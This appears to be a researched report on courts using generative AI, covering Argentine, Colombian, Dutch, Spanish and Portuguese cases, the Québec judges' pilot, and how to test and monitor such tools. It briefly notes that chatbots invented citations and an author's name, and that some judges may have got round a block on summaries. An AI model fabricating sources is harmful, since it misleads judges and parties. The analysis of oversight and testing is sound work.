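### The conviction in Chubut

Two Argentine courts have addressed this issue in the same case. In June 2025, a judge sitting alone in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The case against him relied heavily on security camera footage. The defence objected that it had seen no records of how the police extracted the footage, and that an expert's report comparing the images was dated later than the day announced for the examination. The judge rejected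 both objections in point IV of his judgment.

A line in Spanish that he had not written appeared just above point IV. It introduced the point as re-edited, without citations and "listo para copiar y pegar" (ready to copy and paste).

Neither party had complained about AI. The appeal court noticed the line while examining the objections, and in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025) it annulled the conviction on its own initiative. Judge Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, gave several reasons:

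- The judge had used a chatbot on a central question, the validity of the two main pieces of evidence.
- He had not recorded what he asked it to do, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning.
- The leftover line showed that he had not reviewed the text properly.
- The passage contained the names of people in the case, which suggested that he had also ignored the province's confidentiality rules for AI.

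She wrote that these points together made it likely that he had delegated the decision, although the accused was entitled to a judgment by the competent human judge. The appeal court ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred the first judge's conduct to the province's highest court.

That court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut (2026), reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026 after the prosecutors complained. It held that courts review the reasons a judge states, including whether they are rational, sufficient and consistent, but not the tools he used to reach them. His deliberation is secret, and he need not account for the material he considered or rejected. The province's AI rules bind judges, but a breach voids a judgment only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Being unable to reconstruct how a judge wrote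 his text does not prove either effect. The court sent the case to a new appeal panel to decide the objections the first panel had left open.

The second decision takes the better view of what should void a judgment. The judge could have used the chatbot in very different ways and still left that line in the text. "Re-edited" suggests that the chatbot reworked an existing text, which may have been the judge's own. The judge had also announced the conviction orally at the end of the trial, although he barely addressed the two objections when he did. Annulling every such judgment would put witnesses and victims through new trials even when the reasons are sound.

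The reversal still leaves a gap, because the Superior Tribunal requires human control to be real, critical and prior to the judgment but does not require the judge to record it. Nobody will know whether that control took place unless the judge accidentally leaves in a line that should have been deleted.

Ordinary review can still find errors in the text. A second appeal judge, Zacchino, noticed that point IV described the footage as "presentada y reproducida" (presented and played), although the prosecution had never played it at the trial. It is unclear whether the chatbot or the judge introduced this mistake, but the accused's lawyer can challenge the false statement either way.

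Another Argentine court has applied the same approach to lawyers. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), a criminal appeal court in Morón found that a lawyer had left fragments of a chatbot exchange in his appeal. It held that using AI is not in itself a ground for nullity and that the consequences depend on the substance of his arguments and whether anyone was harmed.

### Telling the parties

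In January 2023, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide on appeal whether a health insurer must exempt an autistic boy from fees for his therapy. He ruled for the boy and disclosed in the judgment that he had used ChatGPT, printing the four questions he had put to it and its answers. One question was whether courts should grant such claims, which comes close to asking for the decision.

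The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reasoned through the case and reached his decision before he used the chatbot, so the chatbot had not replaced him. But the Court held that judges must be open about their use of such tools, check the output and remain responsible for it, and may not let the tools reason or assess evidence for them. The Court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which appeared in December 2024.

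The finding about the order of events is less certain than the rest, because a judgment shows where the chatbot's answers appear in the text but not when the judge typed the questions. Still, the judge's disclosure gave the insurer and the higher court something to examine, which Judge Estefanía found lacking in Chubut.

CEPEJ's guidelines recommend that courts clearly document the use of generative AI "in any aspect of judicial decision-making", and they give parties the right to know which parts of a decision it assisted. In Portugal, the judges' governing council has also called for judges to declare AI use expressly in the judgment, according to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026). The article calls this a requirement in one place and a recommendation in another, so it is unclear what happens to a judge who omits the declaration. The AI Act's duties to tell people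 about high-risk systems and explain their role will not apply in practice until December 2027.

There are reasonable arguments against disclosure. Courts do not tell the parties which paragraphs a trainee drafted. Labelling a judgment as AI-assisted could prompt appeals even when the judgment is sound, or lead judges to use AI tools secretly. And if the parties could read the AI draft itself, the losing party would ask why the judge departed from it, although CEPEJ says that judges need not justify doing so.

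These arguments mostly concern the judge's queries and rejected drafts, which courts have good reason to keep confidential. They are weaker objections to a short note on what a tool contributed to the final text. Such a note helps because models and trainees make different mistakes. A party who knows that a tool extracted the arrival time will compare it with the airline's document, and one who knows that a tool summarised the pleadings will check whether the summary omits an argument. A sentence such as "A drafting tool prepared the paragraphs on distance and interest, and the judge checked them against the file" would be enough. The software can insert the first half automatically, so that disclosure does not depend on anyone remembering it, but only the judge can truthfully add that the paragraphs were checked.

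CEPEJ's phrase "any aspect" is probably too broad for notes disclosing AI use in judgments. If every judgment mentioned the spell checker and the search engine, parties would soon stop reading the notes. The duty to disclose matters most for tools that select or summarise facts, propose a result, or write reasons.

CEPEJ's guidelines go further on explanation. They say that systems should reveal their internal inference process, and they recommend using only interpretable models that do so. Taken literally, this would exclude the large language models that the same guidelines allow, because nobody can fully trace how those models produce their answers. A court can realistically give the parties only the source of each statement and the judge's own reasons.

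Disclosure also affects how much anyone can learn about how common the problem is. Judge Estefanía wrote that her court would never have discovered the chatbot without the leftover line. The Spanish case below came to light in the same way. Known cases are therefore mostly those in which a judge carelessly left evidence, which makes them a poor guide to how many others there are.

### Facts taken from a chatbot

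Disclosing AI use in the judgment comes too late if the tool has supplied a fact that the parties could have disputed. This problem arose in the Netherlands when a homeowner in the province of Gelderland sued a neighbour who had added a floor to his house. According to *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter op weg naar verantwoord gebruik*, an article on generative AI in Dutch civil courts, the claimant said that the extension had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. To calculate the loss, the judge needed to know how long such panels last and what electricity costs.

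In its judgment of 7 June 2024, the court based both figures partly on ChatGPT. It estimated that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years, settled on 27.5, and used a price of €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. Jacobs reports in *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict* that this was the first such use by a Dutch judge and that many experts questioned it. CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* (2025) describes the figures as estimates the judge obtained from ChatGPT.

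The figures may well be reasonable, but they affect the amount directly:

loss = kilowatt-hours lost per year × price × remaining years

Suppose the panels are fifteen years old and lose 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At €0.30 each, the loss is €300 a year. The table shows how the total depends on the assumed lifespan:

| Assumed life of the panels | Years remaining | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 10 | €3,000 |
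| 27.5 years | 12.5 | €3,750 |
| 30 years | 15 | €4,500 |

The neighbour has an interest in arguing for 25 years, and the claimant may own a warranty that supports 30. Whether the judge must hear them first depends on what kind of fact this is. Under Dutch procedural law, a judge may use generally known facts and general rules of experience even if nobody has mentioned them. She may not decide against a party based on other information that the party had no proper chance to comment on. French and German law draw a similar line, as does the European Court of Human Rights. In *Krčmář v. Czech Republic* (2000), it found a violation because a constitutional court had gathered documents itself and based its decision on them without showing them to the parties.

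The remaining life of solar panels installed in 2009 depends on the product, and even the chatbot gave a range, so it is not generally known in the way that the freezing point of water is. The average electricity price comes closer to being generally known, because anyone can look it up in official statistics, but then the judge should cite the statistics. A chatbot's answer does not turn a disputed estimate into common knowledge, however confidently it is worded. It also gives the parties very little to check, because the same question worded differently may produce another number.

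The judge would do better to ask the model where reliable data on the lifespan of panels are published, then read the data and send them to the parties with a week to respond. If the parties agree on 27.5 years, the court saves the cost of an expert, and otherwise it may need to appoint one.

The same applies to some legal ideas. A court may research the law without asking the parties, and it need not send them a list of search results. But article 16 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires a judge to invite the parties' observations before she bases her decision on a legal ground she has raised herself. German courts must also point out a decisive legal aspect that a party has evidently overlooked. If a tool suggests revising the hay contract under article 1195, which neither side has mentioned, the judge has to put the suggestion to the parties before she uses it, even if it is correct.

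CEPEJ also recommends "equal access for all parties to AI-generated outputs" to protect equality between them. Sharing every summary and draft would expose the court's deliberations. It makes more sense to share outputs that introduce new facts, and neutral working documents such as a table of disputed points, which the parties can help correct.

### The Spanish fine

A magistrate at one of Spain's provincial courts, which usually decide in panels, fed case documents into ChatGPT and used it to draft a judgment. He then forgot to delete his exchanges with the chatbot from the text. The Portugal Post, relying on the Spanish newspaper El Español, adds that he had presented the text to his colleagues as his own legal analysis.

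The official in charge of the disciplinary case proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of €501. According to apd.cat, he argued that the magistrate had evaded his judicial function by presenting a judgment that only appeared to be reasoned. This disciplinary charge was based on the same concern as the facade objection. The public prosecutor's office saw no offence and wanted the case closed.

The disciplinary commission of the judicial council instead fined the judge €1,000, by a majority, for a serious offence under article 418.8 of the law on the judiciary, which punishes judges who reveal, outside the established channels, facts they learned in office. It rejected the more serious charge because he had used ChatGPT to assist him, not to replace him. ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* points out that the provision does not mention AI.

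Reports conflict over when a Spanish judge was fined for using ChatGPT to draft a ruling. The OECD's incident entry, *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026), is dated 27 April, but apd.cat still described the case as undecided on 16 May. By the autumn, a forum of Spanish jurists was treating the case as resolved (El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*), so the fine appears to be the commission's final decision.

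The commission fined the magistrate for disclosing information rather than for his reasoning. This ground for the fine would not have existed if he had put the same questions to a tool provided by the justice administration. The case therefore gives little guidance on how much of a judgment a judge may leave to an official tool. ZOL FM mentions only a draft, but The Portugal Post reports that the text went to the court registry with the exchanges still in it. If the parties received the judgment in that form, the fine did not help them, because it did not correct the judgment.

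### Invented precedents in judgments

The president of Portugal's Supreme Court has confirmed disciplinary proceedings against judges for gross negligence in using AI. According to The Portugal Post, their rulings cited precedents that do not exist and misquoted statutes.

Invented citations may also come from lawyers. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel mentions a case in Rosario in which a lawyer cited a non-existent precedent and attributed it to the chamber hearing his case. Those judges were very likely to notice, but a judge who receives a false reference to a distant court can easily copy it into her judgment without using a chatbot at all. She therefore has to check the parties' citations as well as her own tool's.

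Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no European appeal ruling from 2025 or 2026 on invented citations in a judgment. The closest documented case is from the United States, where, according to the Cámara, federal judge Julien Neals had to replace a decision in a securities case after non-existent precedents were discovered in it.

A European court of appeal would probably first ask whether the result is right without the citation. In Germany, a court hearing an appeal on points of law dismisses it if the judgment is correct for other reasons. The French Cour de cassation may replace a wrong legal ground with a correct one, or disregard a wrong ground that was superfluous. Suppose the sheep judgment cites an invented ruling to show that leaving a gate open is a fault. The sign, the neighbour's testimony and article 1240 support the same conclusion, and no earlier ruling would have bound the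 judge. The appeal court would probably uphold the judgment and give better reasons for it. If the judgment's only argument were that the Cour de cassation had "consistently held" something it never held, the appeal court would have no grounds for upholding it.

This approach is sensible but perhaps too forgiving. A false citation is also evidence that the judge did not look up the source, so she is more likely to have left other parts of the draft unchecked. The court of appeal should therefore read the rest of the judgment more sceptically than usual, especially the findings of fact. CEPEJ recommends automatic checks of legal citations, with a warning about any that the software cannot find in an official database. Such a check is much cheaper than dealing with false citations on appeal. It costs almost nothing per judgment and would catch most citations of sources that do not exist.

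### What a party can do

| Remedy | What it can put right | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Slips in writing or arithmetic | The reasons calculate €18,000, but the operative part orders €28,800 | It cannot change what the judge actually decided |
| Appeal | Wrong facts, wrong law, an unanswered decisive argument | The judgment ignores the customer's time-limit defence | Deadlines, costs and minimum values |
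| Annulment | Missing reasons or a serious breach of procedure | The court decides on documents that a party never saw | Courts usually require a real effect on the party's rights |
| Discipline | The judge's misconduct | The Spanish fine for disclosing case data | It leaves the judgment as it is |
| State liability | Financial loss | A party loses money through a wrong judgment that no appeal can repair | Strict conditions for judicial acts |

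Germany, France and Spain all have a quick procedure for correcting obvious slips in a judgment, but it covers few errors made by language models. In the diesel case discussed earlier, the tool read 100,000 kilometres as 10,000. If the judge adopted the wrong mileage in her reasons, she meant to award €28,800, so the award is not an obvious slip and the manufacturer has to appeal. In Germany, a party can also ask the court to correct the factual part of a judgment, but normally only within two weeks of receiving it.

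Appeals are the main remedy for errors in judgments, but they are often unavailable for the mass claims that courts most want to automate. If an airline passenger loses a €400 claim in a German court, the claim is below the minimum value for an ordinary appeal, so she can appeal only if the court grants leave. If the court ignored her decisive argument, she has two weeks from learning of the breach to complain to the same court that it denied her a hearing. If that fails, she can turn to the Federal Constitutional Court, which accepts very few complaints. If the court considered her argument but got the arrival time wrong, she may have no remedy. Low-value claims suit drafting tools in other ways, but they need better checking before judgment because errors are hard to correct afterwards.

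There is no settled rule on annulling a judgment for misuse of AI. El Derecho's introduction to its forum notes that Spain has no express procedural provision on whether a judgment written with improper use of AI is valid. In the forum's first contribution, Villafáñez Gallego finds that the response so far has been mainly sanctions. If European courts follow the reasoning from Chubut, a party who finds a leftover prompt should examine the passage closely and show which argument the court failed to answer or which fact it got wrong, rather than rest her case on the prompt itself.

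CEPEJ's guidelines seem to promise broader state liability than most national laws provide. They call for the state to take responsibility for harm caused by judicial errors or failures of generative AI, and not to use the technology's complexity as an excuse. But they want this done in line with existing principles, which restrict claims tightly. In Germany, a person can normally claim damages for a wrong judgment only if the judge's breach of duty was a crime. France requires gross fault or a denial of justice. Spain's constitution provides compensation both for judicial error and for the abnormal functioning of the justice system. The second ground might suit a faulty tool better, since a ministry that installs defective software is not giving judgment. A similar argument might avoid the German restriction, but it has yet to be tested.

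All five remedies deal with one case at a time, but a tool can make the same mistake in hundreds. Suppose a court discovers that its program used the time the plane landed instead of the time its door opened, and that judges signed 300 dismissals as a result. The passengers don't know, and most of their deadlines have passed. Final judgments are hard to reopen. German law allows it on a few grounds, such as forged documents and false testimony, and a misread field is not among them. The court can tell the passengers what happened, but it cannot simply decide their cases again. CEPEJ recommends specific procedures for challenging decisions that AI has influenced. One useful procedure, which only legislators can create, would give parties the right to reopen a case within a few months of being notified of a systematic fault.

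## Testing a tool in a pilot and monitoring it in use

A court can deal with a fault much more easily before it installs a tool than after judges have signed 300 wrong dismissals. The AI Act will require providers to test high-risk tools, but those tests do not show how well a tool works when a particular court's judges use it on their own files. The court therefore needs to run its own pilot and have a way to notice if a tool that passed later gets worse.

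### Choosing a use that the court can test

Language models are harder to test than ordinary software. If an ordinary program calculates legal aid correctly for a few well-chosen incomes, it will do so for others, because it applies the same rules each time. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte point out that the same can't be assumed of language models. A model that finds the arrival time in one airline's letter may miss it in the next. Many tasks also have a range of acceptable answers, so the court first has to decide what counts as a good one.

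The presidents conclude that courts should consider using language models only for purposes they can test in a comprehensible way. They would start with small, clearly defined tasks that prepare the decision without influencing its content, such as extracting the date and author of each pleading. They also consider legal research outside the case file easier to test, because each search is a separate step with its own question.

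The argument is sound, but it needs two qualifications. First, testing an unpredictable tool is still useful, even though it can't guarantee that the next answer will be correct. One correct answer is weak evidence about the next case, but 300 correct answers in randomly chosen cases are good evidence of how often the tool fails. Second, research is harder to test than the presidents suggest. Anyone can spot an irrelevant article in a list of results, but only someone who knows the complete list will notice a missing one.

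A court can often make a vague purpose testable by dividing it into parts. There is no answer key for a purpose like "write good reasons", but a reviewer can check whether a draft addresses every defence, whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the sum is right. In the bird-strike case, the remaining question is whether a reasonable airline would have kept a crew on standby. No test can score the answer as simply right or wrong, which is a good reason to leave that question to the judge.

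### Designing the pilot

Suppose a court receives 20,000 flight-delay claims a year and is considering a tool that extracts the facts from each file. It could proceed like this:

1. **State the need.** "Judges spend 25 minutes per file looking for the same eight facts" is a need that a tool can meet or fail to meet. "The court should use AI" is not.
2. **Measure the present process.** Before anyone sees the tool, the court times a sample of cases and has reviewers count the errors in them.
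3. **Choose a comparison group** that works without the tool during the same period.
4. **Set pass and stop criteria in writing.** The tool might pass if it saves ten minutes per case and reviewers find no serious error in 300 outputs. The court might stop the pilot if case data leaks or the same serious error occurs twice.
5. **Run the pilot** until the sample is large enough, without changing the criteria.
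6. **Publish the results,** including the bad ones.
7. **Decide** whether to adopt the tool, change it and test again, or drop it.

The comparison group matters because other things also affect how many cases judges finish. If an airline settles a thousand claims in March, judges will finish more cases that month with or without the tool. In Germany, the right to the lawful judge prevents a court from redistributing cases for an experiment, but the court can offer the tool in only some cases, such as those with even file numbers. It should then compare all even-numbered cases with all odd-numbered ones, whether or not the judge used the tool. Judges might use the tool mainly in easy cases, so counting only the cases where they used it could make it look faster than it is.

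A court can also stagger the start, for example by giving the tool to one chamber in January, another in April and a third in July. The chambers still waiting serve as the comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. It suits courts because every chamber eventually gets the tool.

Some German pilots have ended with a clear decision but no published figures. Hesse tried its software robots at two local courts for about a year, but the presidents' survey gives no figure for the "marginal" gains, so another state cannot tell whether they were one minute per case or ten. The presidents recommend evaluating every pilot, ideally with academics, for benefits, incidents, user satisfaction and quality. However, they suggest only that the participants share the reports internally, which would help other ministries but not the parties or outside researchers.

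CEPEJ found that countries do not systematically collect data on the effects of these tools. Consistent with this, searches up to 5 December 2026 found no European pilot with published measurements of how a language model changed judges' work. The Italian ratings of tax summaries and the Erlangen tests of pseudonymisation measured only the quality of the output, and a court also needs to know how a tool affects judges' work.

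### The Québec pilot

The most detailed published pilot comes from Canada. Québec has codified its private law, but its courts follow the common law tradition, in which judges are former practising lawyers and write long individual opinions. Results on finding articles in a code should therefore apply in Europe better than results on writing opinions.

Several judges of the Superior Court of Québec, which hears civil, commercial, family and criminal cases, were already using consumer chatbots on their own. The court responded with a 98-day controlled trial, from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026, described in its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). It chose 22 judges, about 11% of its total, from 42 volunteers. It sorted the volunteers by area of law, region and comfort with technology, then drew at random within each category.

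The judges fell into three groups. Group A had access to the tool throughout the pilot, group B lost access before the end, and group C started later. The court had also planned a control group but dropped it because the weekly meetings and individual support took too much effort.

The judges received nine specialised tools inside Microsoft Teams rather than one general assistant. They could use these tools to revise and translate text, find provisions, correct citations, consult an internal family law handbook and solve computer problems. The court configured the tools to refuse requests to help with a decision, draft a judgment, interpret a legal text, summarise a long document or write a legal opinion. It also told judges not to enter personal or confidential information about pending cases, because it could not guarantee that all processing would stay in Canada. The pilot therefore did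 not test how the tools handle case files.

The court's staff wrote ten test questions for each tool and scored the answers themselves:

| Tool | Sessions | Score out of 10 | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | 479 | 9.3 | Not scored |
| Translator | 154 | 9.8 | Not scored |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 67 | 8.9 | 70% |
| Civil Code | 54 | 9.0 | 70% |
| Computer support | 40 | 8.6 | 70% |
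| Family law handbook | 38 | 7.0 | 40% |
| Citation correction | 33 | 8.8 | 90% |
| Criminal Code | 17 | 7.8 | 50% |
| Bankruptcy and Insolvency Act | 11 | 9.0 | 80% |

The tools for statutes and the handbook were meant to reproduce passages word for word, which made them easy to test. They quoted correctly for all 50 questions. Their weakness was leaving things out. Three of the ten Civil Code answers were incomplete, even though the testers could ask a follow-up question when the first answer was missing something. A correctly quoted rule without its exception can be worse for a judge than no answer, because it gives her no reason to keep looking.

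Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% agreed that the tools had helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and 58% that the tools had improved their preparatory work. Only 47% found that the tools helped them find research avenues faster, and 21% reported that the tools had sometimes misled them. In an earlier survey of 17 judges, 76% reported moderate or significant time savings, although 65% felt their workload had stayed the same. For legal research, 71% considered a rival tool from a Québec legal information centre more reliable.

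### Problems and recommendations

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations and called the problem marginal compared with 893 sessions. That comparison is too generous because the count covers only errors that somebody noticed and recorded, and nobody systematically checked the sessions. In the tests, where somebody did check, the citation tool invented an author's first name. Judges still gave that tool one of the highest satisfaction ratings, and the court suggests that they may not notice such errors.

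The safeguards are also hard to assess. Six of the 19 judges reported using the tools to summarise texts or documents, although the court had blocked summaries of long ones. They may have summarised only short texts or found a way round the restriction. The court could not check which, because each judge's conversations were visible only to that judge.

Just before the launch, Microsoft replaced the underlying model with a newer version. This changed the tools' behaviour enough that the court retested all nine and postponed the start by several weeks. The court later had to reconfigure some tools because of bugs, which interrupted the service. It had no AI specialists and needed the justice ministry's permission to hire any. It hesitated to rely on the ministry's technicians because their choices could have influenced what judges saw.

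The court made seven recommendations:

- build up its own technical expertise, on which the others depend;
- offer the tools to all volunteer judges, with more training and continuing evaluation;
- reduce hallucinations, connect the tools to one another and loosen some restrictions on the writing tools;
- follow use over time to detect over-reliance;
- define forbidden uses, mandatory checks and a procedure for errors;
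- share the results with other courts;
- plan and pay for permanent maintenance.

A wider rollout does not seem to have followed quickly. On 4 September 2026, Québec's courts adopted common guidelines aimed particularly at judges who have no authorised tool, according to the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). The Canadian Press (2026) reports that these judges must not enter draft judgments or notes on pending cases into AI tools, and must turn off any use of their input for training.

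### What volunteers can and cannot show

Volunteers are good at finding out whether a tool works at all. The Québec judges discovered unplanned uses, such as transcribing scanned handwritten notes, and complained about having to switch between nine tools. A few interested users can reveal such uses and problems within weeks.

The pilot's results cannot show what an average judge would gain, because about four fifths of the court's judges did not volunteer. Selecting randomly among those who did does not correct for that. The 17 judges who would be comfortable continuing make up 89% of those surveyed but only about 9% of the whole court. People still cite such figures as proof of success. In Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts*, the Ontario judge Presser cites the 89%, along with the 84% who consider AI compatible with the judicial function. But the survey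 asked about compatibility "provided a clear governance framework is in place", a condition under which a sceptic could also agree.

All seven judges in group A had a positive experience, as did five of the six in group C, but only one of the six in group B, which lost access to the tools. The court infers that continuity of access matters more than when access begins. That may be true, but the judges in group B may simply have been annoyed at losing a tool. A more useful result is that only two of them noticed a gap in their work afterwards. The court takes this to mean that the group had not yet fully adopted the tools, but it could also mean that the tools had not saved them much.

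The pilot's main weakness was that the court measured only use and opinions. Although there was no separate control group, the court could have compared group C's work with that of groups A and B while group C was waiting, if it had recorded times and error counts. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence that it had no influence, since people often fail to notice when a draft has anchored them.

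### How many outputs to check

A small test can miss a serious problem. If a tool makes a serious error with probability *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. A court that finds no serious error in 300 such outputs can therefore rule out serious error rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. More generally, if *n* outputs contain no serious errors, the highest rate the court cannot rule out at that level is about 3/*n*.

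For the court with 20,000 cases a year, clean samples of different sizes would mean the following:

| Outputs checked, no serious error | Highest rate still compatible | Serious errors per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 5,200 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 1,160 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 20 |

The first two rows apply to Québec. A tool that quotes the Civil Code correctly ten times out of ten could still have an error rate of 26%, and even the 50 correct quotations from all five tools are consistent with a rate of almost 6%.

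The 200 errors are an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. This limit applies to errors in the tool's output, some of which judges will catch. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often judges make serious errors without the tool. If they make them in only 0.2% of these cases, a clean sample of 300 is not enough.

A single serious error in the 300 outputs raises the upper bound on the rate of serious errors to about 1.6%, or about 315 cases a year. Once that error is fixed, the court needs to check a fresh sample before reporting a clean result. Rechecking the same 300 outputs isn't enough, because the developers may have repaired only the cases they saw.

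The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample doubles to about 2%, or 400 cases. A random sample may also contain too few difficult cases. If 5% of the claims involve a contested defence such as a bird strike, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 outputs are clean, the error rate for such claims could still be as high as 18%. The court should therefore draw a separate, larger sample of the difficult cases.

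Checking a tool's outputs takes little time compared with the time the tool is supposed to save. The Los Angeles review of debt cases took an average of 14 minutes per file. At that rate, one person can check 300 outputs in 70 hours. A tool that saved ten minutes in each of 20,000 cases a year would free more than 3,300 hours.

### Monitoring, updates and withdrawal

A pilot tests one version of a tool on cases from one period. Afterwards the provider may replace the model, lawyers may change how they write, and legislators may change the compensation rules. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte therefore want courts to revalidate models, and to adjust a tool or take it out of service if it has got worse. They also want every AI application to keep logs, even where the AI Act does not require it.

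To test updates, the court needs a fixed set of closed cases with correct answers, which it keeps from the developer. Before any judge sees a new version, the court runs it on this set in an isolated environment and compares the answers case by case, because totals can mislead. Suppose the old version got six of 300 cases wrong and the new one gets four wrong. If the old errors were misspelt names and the new ones are missed time-limit defences, the court should refuse the update despite the lower total. The contract has to require the provider to announce updates and keep the old version running for a while, so that the court can refuse an update.

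A fixed set of test cases does not reveal changes in the incoming files, so the court should also check a random sample of outputs from current work. If a new fault affects 5% of outputs, a monthly sample of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one faulty output, but if the fault affects 1%, the chance is only 22%.

The court also depends on its judges to report errors. They will report more if they can send the passage and a short comment with a button beside the output than if they have to fill in a form on the intranet. Someone with the authority to switch off the function has to read the reports the same day. The presidents recommend suspending a system, in case of doubt, when users have no practical way to correct its faults in individual cases.

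A court can withdraw a tool only if it can manage without it. If the court has cut posts because the tool saves time, switching it off for three weeks creates a backlog, and managers will be tempted to leave a faulty tool running. The court also has to find the cases the fault has already affected. In the example of the 300 wrong dismissals, it would need to know which version of the program processed each claim.

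### Logging use without supervising judges

A log kept to monitor the tool can also reveal how a judge works. Removing the judge's name does not help much, because the court's plan for allocating cases shows who handles which file number. Québec avoided this problem by preventing the court's leadership and the ministry from seeing conversations with the tool, according to the Superior Court of Québec's public summary, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). This protects judges well, but it also left the court unable to verify its count of hallucinations.

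A court can get most of the benefit of both by separating the records:

| Record | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version, function used, time, technical errors | IT service | Finding faults and outages |
| Key that links an output to a file number | A person chosen by the judges, who uses it only after a confirmed fault | Finding affected cases |
| Questions, drafts and corrections | The judge, unless she attaches them to an error report | Her own work |
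| Totals for groups of at least ten judges | Court administration and the public | Planning and published results |

The minimum group size matters. Group B in Québec's results had six judges, so each judge accounts for 17 percentage points, and colleagues who know the six might guess which of them liked the tool.

Reviewers of the monthly sample need the tool's original output and the case file, but not the judge's name or final text. They can then count the tool's mistakes without learning whether the judge caught them. The court can find out how many errors judges catch by planting some in the tool's output.

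Technical barriers can be removed later, so the court should also put the rules in writing. The rules should state how long the court keeps each record and forbid any use of the records in appraisals. In Germany, introducing new technology regularly requires the judges' councils to participate, which gives judges a chance to negotiate these rules before logging begins.
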